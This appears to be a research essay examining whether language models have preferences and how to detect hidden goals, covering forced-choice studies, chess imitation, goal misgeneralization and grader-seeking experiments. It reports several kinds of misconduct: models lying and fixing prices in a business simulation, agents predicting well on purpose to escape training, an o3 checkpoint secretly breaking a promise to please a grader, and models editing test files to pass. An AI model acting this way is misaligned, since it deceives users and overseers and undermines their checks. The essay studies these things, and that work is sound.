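Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy, meaning that the models no longer flatter the user but choose a different question when an honest answer would hurt. The labels came from the models themselves, so a model's label and its choice could both reflect the same trained caution about a subject. When the researchers used the majority label of all 20 models instead, the main pattern held, although the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.64. It is also unclear what a user would notice, since someone who asks a single question gives the model no other question to choose.

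The last experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work. The models favored professional, scientific and technical services and avoided real estate. They agreed less about industry sectors (median rank correlation of 0.53 between models) than about types of question (0.79).

Position often mattered more than content. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 Elo points toward the first option, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second, a departure of about 5.5 nats from even odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points toward the second option. Models that reasoned before choosing had much smaller biases, averaging 101 points against 417 for the others.

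Position bias also creates cycles, because a model that always takes the first option is in effect choosing at random when the order is random. On the questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six most position-biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation of −0.43 was no longer significant. On the professional tasks, the same kind of exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all models because they consider the choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair as a description of behavior, but choices made without regard to the options are not evidence of how well ordered a model's preferences are. The link with capability is therefore less secure than a correlation of −0.67 suggests.

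Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model's habit of always answering "A" as expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options made the utilities fit better. But averaging would improve the fit just as much if the habit expressed nothing about the model's preferences.

### Free essays and "leisure" questions

Wang and colleagues also had each model write 20 essays, with free choice of topic, format and style. Llama 3.3 70B then labeled the tone of all 400 essays, classifying 336 as contemplative and 19 as whimsical, the next most common label. Memory was the most common theme, with 38 essays, followed by attention, with 28. Silence and stillness also came up often. The essays resemble the attractor states of models that talk to themselves, but each essay was written in a single reply.

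When given a terminal and web access, the models no longer converged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew Mandelbrot sets and ran Conway's Game of Life, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Their shared taste for contemplation may therefore come partly from the essay form, since people with no assigned subject might also write about memory.

To connect the essays to the choices, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B read essays and invent casual, Quora-style questions that could have prompted them. An essay about the hidden complexity of fungi, for instance, became a question about what makes fungi so special. They compared 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real ones from nine categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgments. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, often by hundreds of Elo points.

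This result links the two ways of measuring preferences. The essays show what a model is likely to write about when the prompt doesn't specify a topic, and the choices show what it picks when it has an alternative. The two measures could have disagreed, since a model might write about stillness only because an open-ended prompt suggests it, and still choose to debug a program if offered that instead.

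However, a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others. The models may have been responding to some trace of machine writing, even though the question writer was told to imitate messy human questions. Many leisure questions may also be requests to explain a concept, like the one about fungi, and the models liked real questions of that kind second best. Running the same procedure on essays by people would be a good control. If models liked the resulting questions equally well, the preference would not depend on the questions coming from their own free writing. Another useful test would be whether each model prefers questions drawn from its own essays to those drawn from another model's.

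The study did not measure departure from pretraining because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it had no base models for comparison. A base model's count could change the conclusion completely. The fine-tuned models wrote 336 contemplative free essays out of 400, which would correspond to a λ of only 0.56 if a base model wrote 300, but 3.86 if it wrote 40. Part of this comparison is possible, since developers have released base versions of at least two of the 20 models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.

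The same gap weakens the claim that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Wang and colleagues argue that companies have strong reasons to train models to do dull work willingly. But human writing often describes people avoiding dull work, and a model could have learned an aversion to it from that writing.

### Scores that change with the setting

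Mazeika and colleagues showed that the utilities they measured barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or inserted long programming logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They gave five models the same choices either with no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

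The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them when writing news.

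For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of five estimates of their utility ratio, taken in different settings, was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this difference is noise. If the ratio never changed and each estimate had a typical error of 10%, the largest would still be about 1.26 times the smallest. Noise of that size couldn't account for 2.47, but the true change is probably somewhat smaller. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the version with no stated purpose was one of the more unusual settings, not a neutral average, so forced choice also has the problem of choosing a baseline.

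Forced choice also hides indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. When they ranked a model's values using only its other answers, the ranking usually matched the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas better than a ranking made without the neutral options. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Some preferences are evidently firm, but forced choice mixes them with answers the model would not otherwise have given. A model that answers "depends" may not be indifferent, however, since developers often train chat models to avoid taking sides.

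A model's measured preferences can change with the character it plays. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted utilities to the choices Google's Gemma-3-27B made among thousands of tasks, and found a direction in its activations that predicted those utilities. Pushing the activations along this direction for the first of two tasks, and the opposite way for the second, moved the model's rate of choosing the first from about 1% to 99%. The team then prompted the model to play an evil character, whose preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). The Assistant's direction still predicted the evil character's choices, though weakly (0.24), and pushing along it still controlled them.

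This is evidence that the choices depend on something like an internal evaluation of the options, rather than on a habitual response to particular words. But the same mechanism operates whichever character the model is playing, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences underlying all the characters.

### Do the choices predict anything else?

A model's preferences are of little interest unless they also appear when no one asks about them. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. The rankings closely predicted which entities the models recommended for donations, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low.

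The donation advice is a weak test, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. When right answers on a reading test would supposedly earn money for one of the entities, the models' preferences had almost no relation to their scores. Two models did slightly better for entities they liked, one tended to do worse, and two showed no relationship. The largest effect was about 64 extra right answers out of 9,427. Longer tasks with tools showed no significant effect, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight one.

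Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a stronger version of this test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

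| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the preferred outcome runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. The other rows show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it. This is the closest test so far to measuring how hard a hen will peck for a dust bath, and the models did not work any harder for the outcomes they preferred. They may not have believed the sponsor was real, but the harmful outcomes came from an equally imaginary sponsor and still made the texts worse. It seems more likely that the harmful outcomes triggered trained caution, while the differences within a model's own ranking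 had little effect on its work.

Some evidence points the other way. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist at a task depends on who will receive the resulting donation. But *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave less weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when playing games than their answers to direct questions implied.

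These results bear on how much Wang and colleagues gained by making models do the chosen task. In experiments with people, real consequences give participants a reason to choose honestly, because the result affects them. Using this method with models assumes that it matters to the model which task it does, and that is much of what the experiment was meant to test.

### Where the two measures agree

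The clearest case of agreement is the coin experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses or avoids in other tests also tilted its prediction of the coin. The other cases lack at least one of the measurements:

| Case | Departure from a reference | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| A probability problem rather than a poisoning script | Yes, compared with the base model | Yes |
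| Contemplative subjects | Unknown without a base model | Yes, in nearly all of 20 models |
| Avoiding unwelcome truths | Not measured | Yes |
| Lives in one country rather than another | Not measured | Yes, but the rates vary with the setting |
| The word "nuanced" | Yes, compared with base model and human text | Not measured |
| The option shown first | Yes, compared with even odds | Treated as an error and removed |

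Forced choice can find preferences that would almost never show in ordinary text. Few prompts lead a model to weigh Japanese lives against American ones, so counting words would miss a preference between them. The departure criterion finds habits that nobody thought to ask about, as when OpenAI's models began to mention goblins. Forced choice could then help test whether such a habit reflects a preference. For example, a researcher could show Llama pairs of abstracts that differ only in whether they contain "nuanced", present each pair in both orders, and ask which abstract it would rather submit. If Llama showed no preference, or chose the abstract without the word, that would support calling its use of "nuanced" a habit rather than a preference.

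Position bias is large and systematic, so it would count as a preference if the only test were departure from even odds. Researchers who use forced choice subtract it because a preference for whatever comes first is not a preference about tasks. This is sensible, but it requires them to decide beforehand what a preference can be about, which they can't determine from the choices alone.

### What a base model's choices would mean

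Given two options and the words "I would prefer", a base model predicts what the writer of that document would say. *do llms have stable preferences*, a LessWrong post, warns that chat models may similarly answer as they predict some persona would. For a base model, prediction is the natural reading of the answers, so the utilities fitted to them describe the people who wrote its training text.

A model that accurately predicts a mix of writers could make choices that form a cycle. Suppose a third of writers rank the seaside first, mountains second and cities last. Another third rank mountains first, cities second and the seaside last, and the rest rank cities first, the seaside second and mountains last. Two thirds then prefer the seaside to mountains, two thirds prefer mountains to cities, and two thirds prefer cities to the seaside. A model that matches these majorities has inconsistent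 preferences even though each writer's ranking is consistent. If fine-tuning then trains the model to predict a single, consistent Assistant, the cycle disappears, and one would expect its choices to be coherent.

A language model can produce coherent utilities that are not its own. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the forced-choice test after telling Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those it produced as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. It would be a mistake to conclude from these results that Llama holds all of these politicians' views.

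A base model can still provide the reference that forced choice lacks. Suppose a fine-tuned model picks a leisure question over a troubleshooting question 90% of the time, and its base model does so 80% of the time. The fitted difference is 2.20 for the fine-tuned model and 1.39 for the base model, so the departure is 0.81. With many options, one could plot the fine-tuned model's scores against the base model's. If the points lie on a straight line with a slope above 1, fine-tuning has only made the model more decisive. Options far from the line are worth investigating. The base model would need a few solved examples that show the format, have "A" and "B" correct equally often, and don't hint at a preference.

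Base models also differ from one another. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked models to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Base Llama 3.2 3B ranked words about achievement and independence higher than base Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked words about love and friendship higher. The fine-tuned versions differed in the same way. So did reward models built on the two families, even when the researchers trained them on identical data.

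Christian and colleagues looked for the words that best separate the fine-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma. They multiplied each word's log ratio by its average probability under the two models, which keeps very rare tokens from dominating the list. "Freedom" was at Llama's end of the list, and "Love" was near the extreme of Gemma's end.

The two companies may have used different text, in which case neither base model departs from its own data. We can't tell from the models' choices alone, and most of the training text is not public. A survey of people could partly substitute for that text. If people chose the seaside over the mountains 60% of the time, and a base model did so 80% of the time regardless of which option came first and under many wordings, then the model would depart from at least one measure of human preferences before any fine-tuning.

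## Goals that leave the training distribution unchanged

The departure criterion can detect a goal only if that goal moves a model's probabilities away from the reference. But people pursue goals when they write, and a model could share one of those goals and still match their text exactly, in which case the criterion would not detect it. Chess is a clear example because a player's goal is well known and the moves are easy to count.

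### A copied chess player

Suppose two networks are trained on thousands of games by one strong player. In a certain position, the player has three reasonable moves, with winning chances of 70%, 60% and 40%, and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(10 × winning chance). The probabilities are then 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. One network might reproduce them by recognizing the kind of position and using learned patterns in the player's choices. The other might estimate each move's winning chance and favor the moves more likely to win. Both have zero departure and the same loss, so neither the criterion nor the training distinguishes them.

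*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) started from Maia, a network trained to predict human moves, and trained copies of it further, each on the games of one amateur. The copies predicted their own player's moves more accurately than Maia did, by over 4 percentage points on average. Using only a player's own moves from 100 games, the researchers could identify that player among 400 in 98% of cases. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) also models individual players, but from fewer games. It measures how often the system's top move matches the human's and how much probability the system assigns to the human's move. A network could score perfectly on both measures whether or not it plays to win.

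The copies by McIlroy-Young and colleagues also became better at predicting serious blunders. The players were trying to win when they blundered, so this doesn't prove that the copies only predict. A network could have a player's goal along with the player's blind spots. Its play would differ from a pure predictor's only if it had learned something the player didn't know, such as how to win a certain endgame, and used it.

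Sampling temperature complicates the example. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a perfect imitator of a group of players, sampled at a temperature of 1, never does better than the best of them. They then trained one network on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and another on games by players rated no higher than 1300. When they lowered the temperature almost to zero, both networks reached about 1500. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice.

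A network that perfectly copies how often players choose each move does not depart from the training data when sampled at a temperature of 1. Near zero, the same network departs enormously, mostly toward winning moves. It would be strange to say that lowering the temperature gave the network a wish to win, since its weights did not change. A low temperature favors whatever move the players make most often, so if that move is a mistake, the network will make it almost every time.

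Looking inside the network is of limited help. The strong chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a network to suggest moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that developers train this network with the cross-entropy loss to match how often a search program, which plays to win, examined each move. Judged by its loss, the network is a predictor. But *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that it represents future moves internally. In positions where the network finds a single best line, a simple readout of its activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

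One would expect a network that plays to win to plan ahead, but one would expect the same of a network that predicts a search, because the search plans ahead. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes puzzles with one winning move, in which the network's middle layers often compute that move but the final layer overrides it in favor of a safer one. This is a mistake whether the network is playing to win or predicting a search, since a good search would usually find the win.

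### Four ways to be missed

The goal may belong to a character. A predictor can write the thriller's kidnapper, who wants money, without wanting money itself. A departure of zero is arguably the right answer there, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A perfect predictor of stories about ruthless executives might write the same messages, and in a real market the lies would do the same damage whether or not the predictor wanted the profit.

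A model may also have a goal that accurate prediction serves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several agents with such goals among the things a language model might be internally. One wants to minimize its loss. Another wants to predict accurately over the long run, and might accept a bad prediction now to make later ones easier. During pretraining, a bad prediction would not make later ones easier, because the next token comes from the data whatever the model predicts, so this agent's predictions would match the data.

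Once the model writes its own text, things change. If ordinary text costs it 2 nats per token and a repetitive loop costs 0.1, then steering into a loop at a one-time cost of 5 nats pays for itself in three tokens. (Base models do fall into loops, but ordinary copying explains that well enough.)

A more worrying agent on the list wants something unrelated to prediction, such as power. The paper argues that such an agent must either lose accuracy or predict well on purpose so that training doesn't change it. In the second case, its departure is zero for as long as it thinks it is in training. According to the paper, this is less likely for predictors than for models trained toward complicated goals, because "predict the next token" is about as simple as any goal the agent could have instead.

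Other goals show up only in rare situations. Suppose a goal affects one prompt in a million, where it raises the probability of some reply from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The departure on that prompt is 6.9 nats, but the average over all prompts is about 0.000007 nats. A test with 10,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of including an affected prompt. The repairs that keep learning errors from counting as preferences make this problem worse, because they discard departures that barely affect the average loss or don't hold across many prompts.

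Someone who guesses the right prompt can still find such a departure. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax, without any chat format, it always changed the subject immediately.

Finally, the goal may already be in the fine-tuning data, as the goblins probably were for GPT-5.5. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) deliberately put goals in the data. They placed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a workspace where satisfying the user, OpenAI's leadership and the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training) required different actions, and told it to satisfy one of them. They kept only the runs in which it did so, had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained a copy to imitate the result.

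A copy that fits this data perfectly does not depart from it, even though the researchers made the copy to please one party. Comparing the copy with the original gpt-oss-120b would reveal the change, but only if the goal was not also part of the earlier model's training. Marks and colleagues favor adding stories about admirable AI systems to the pretraining text, and if developers do that, the base model will learn the goal too.

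### Two goals in one video game

Researchers found a version of this problem in small game-playing agents before they worried about it in chatbots. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train an agent to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

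The agent learned to finish these levels reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles but used that skill for the wrong purpose, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

"Get the coin" and "go right" call for the same moves in every training level, so watching the agent finish 100,000 of them would not favor one goal over the other. Even in the new levels, a careless observer could mistake going right for seeking the coin, because the coin is often on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the 59% is weak evidence that the agent had any interest in coins.

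Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both ways of varying the training require someone to notice beforehand which two goals it fails to distinguish.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line first). It isn't clear that this was a mistake, since the training had never distinguished color from shape.

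This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save the departure criterion by testing models in new situations. The training data doesn't imply a particular probability for the gem, because a predictor that had watched only yellow lines could reasonably extend the pattern either way. There is therefore no fixed reference to depart from. A base model always gives a probability, even for an unfamiliar prompt, but that probability reflects how the model happens to generalize as much as it reflects the data.

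### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem without needing a reference distribution of human text. They asked whether training by reward makes a model pursue the grader's approval rather than what its users or developers want. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, the two motives produce the same behavior, as with the coin and the wall. So the researchers altered what the model believed about the grader and measured whether its behavior changed accordingly.

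They did this with synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model trains on invented articles, memos and textbooks set in a world where some claim is true. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents covered only what each party likes and never showed a model acting on it, because then the copies could simply have imitated that behavior. The measure is

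grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't) − (rate when users like them and the grader doesn't)

If the rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points and the model is following the grader. If the rates are reversed, it is following users. A model that habitually writes comprehensions might use them 80% of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero. Counting words cannot distinguish these cases. For example, a model that followed the grader completely would use comprehensions in all of one copy's programs and none of the other's, so in the pooled output it would seem to have no preference between the two styles.

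The researchers also report the gap in log odds. In those units, the gap is the λ of the departure criterion, with the oppositely trained copy as the reference.

The opposition between the two parties matters because the team's early tests, which taught models about only one party at a time, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model devoted to its users could adopt the grader's taste by assuming that users share it.

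The main subjects were four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favor of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

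A further experiment used honesty in place of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
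| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would probably run the unit tests. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

The 87% rate is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents. Eagerness to finish, indifference to promises or a wish to please the grader could each explain that earlier rate. The 9% rate makes the first two explanations much harder to defend, because that copy gave up on finishing once it learned that the grader preferred honesty, even though the leadership in its documents wanted the task done.

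The method also identified models known to have cheated. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and the open model Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where they learned to pass by editing the test files. After this training, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the rise.

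Stating what the grader rewards in the prompt would be simpler, and sometimes that works. In the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, but answered 4 after a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. However, models can also recognize such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code in the style the user wanted.

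The results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also produces false negatives. On three of four tests, the model built to please users slightly favored the grader over them, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They acknowledge that with an unfamiliar model, a gap of zero could mean either that the model doesn't pursue the grader's approval or that it didn't absorb the documents.

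A large gap also doesn't show why the model wants approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

The same design could separate the two chess networks if they could read. Stalemate, in which a player has no legal move but is not in check, normally counts as a draw. One copy of each network would learn that stalemate now counts as a win for the side that forces it, and another copy that it counts as a loss for that side. All the copies would also learn that the player died before the rule changed. A network that predicts the player should choose the same moves in both copies. One that plays to win should try to force stalemate if it learned that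 this wins and avoid forcing it if it learned that this loses, even if it had matched every move frequency in the original games.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A defender of the departure criterion can accept all of this and reply that systematic departure from the reference is enough to show that a model has a preference, while the absence of departure leaves the question open. This reply works logically, because a goal that the criterion misses can't refute the claim that departure is sufficient evidence.

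The test could be limited to inferring preferences from departure, but that gives up the prediction that made the idea attractive in 2023, that a model with preferences would depart from its training data. The commenter who started the discussion expected a hidden agent to deviate from prediction, and an agent that predicts well in order to survive training is a counterexample. Inferring preferences from departure also has problems, since overconfidence and a bias toward the first option are both systematic departures that few people would call preferences.

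For safety, a clean result matters more than a detected departure, because developers want to know whether they can trust a model that looks normal. But a clean result can be weak evidence. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous goal, and a departure test detects 30% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless models. A clean result then lowers the chance of a dangerous goal only from 10% to 7.6%. If the dangerous models match the data on purpose, the test flags them no more often than harmless ones, and the chance stays at 10%.

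Another defense is that the criterion applies to the model and not to its characters. This answers the kidnapper example, and the copied chess player example if the wish to win belongs only to the player the network is predicting. It doesn't answer the examples of an agent that predicts well for its own reasons or a goal that appears once in a million prompts, because there the goal belongs to the network by assumption. A goal that comes from the fine-tuning data could belong to the network or to a character.

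The distinction between model and character is also less clear than the defense requires. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, but the user is still deceived. If the training examples contain the same denials, the network's replies match them exactly.

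I think the defense is right about what the criterion measures and unhelpful about what to do next.

Someone deciding whether to give a model access to a bank account needs to know what it will do with that access, whichever part of the system the goal belongs to. The hope in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that language models are only predictors is based on an argument about which goals training can most easily produce. Finding no departure from the training data adds very little to that argument.
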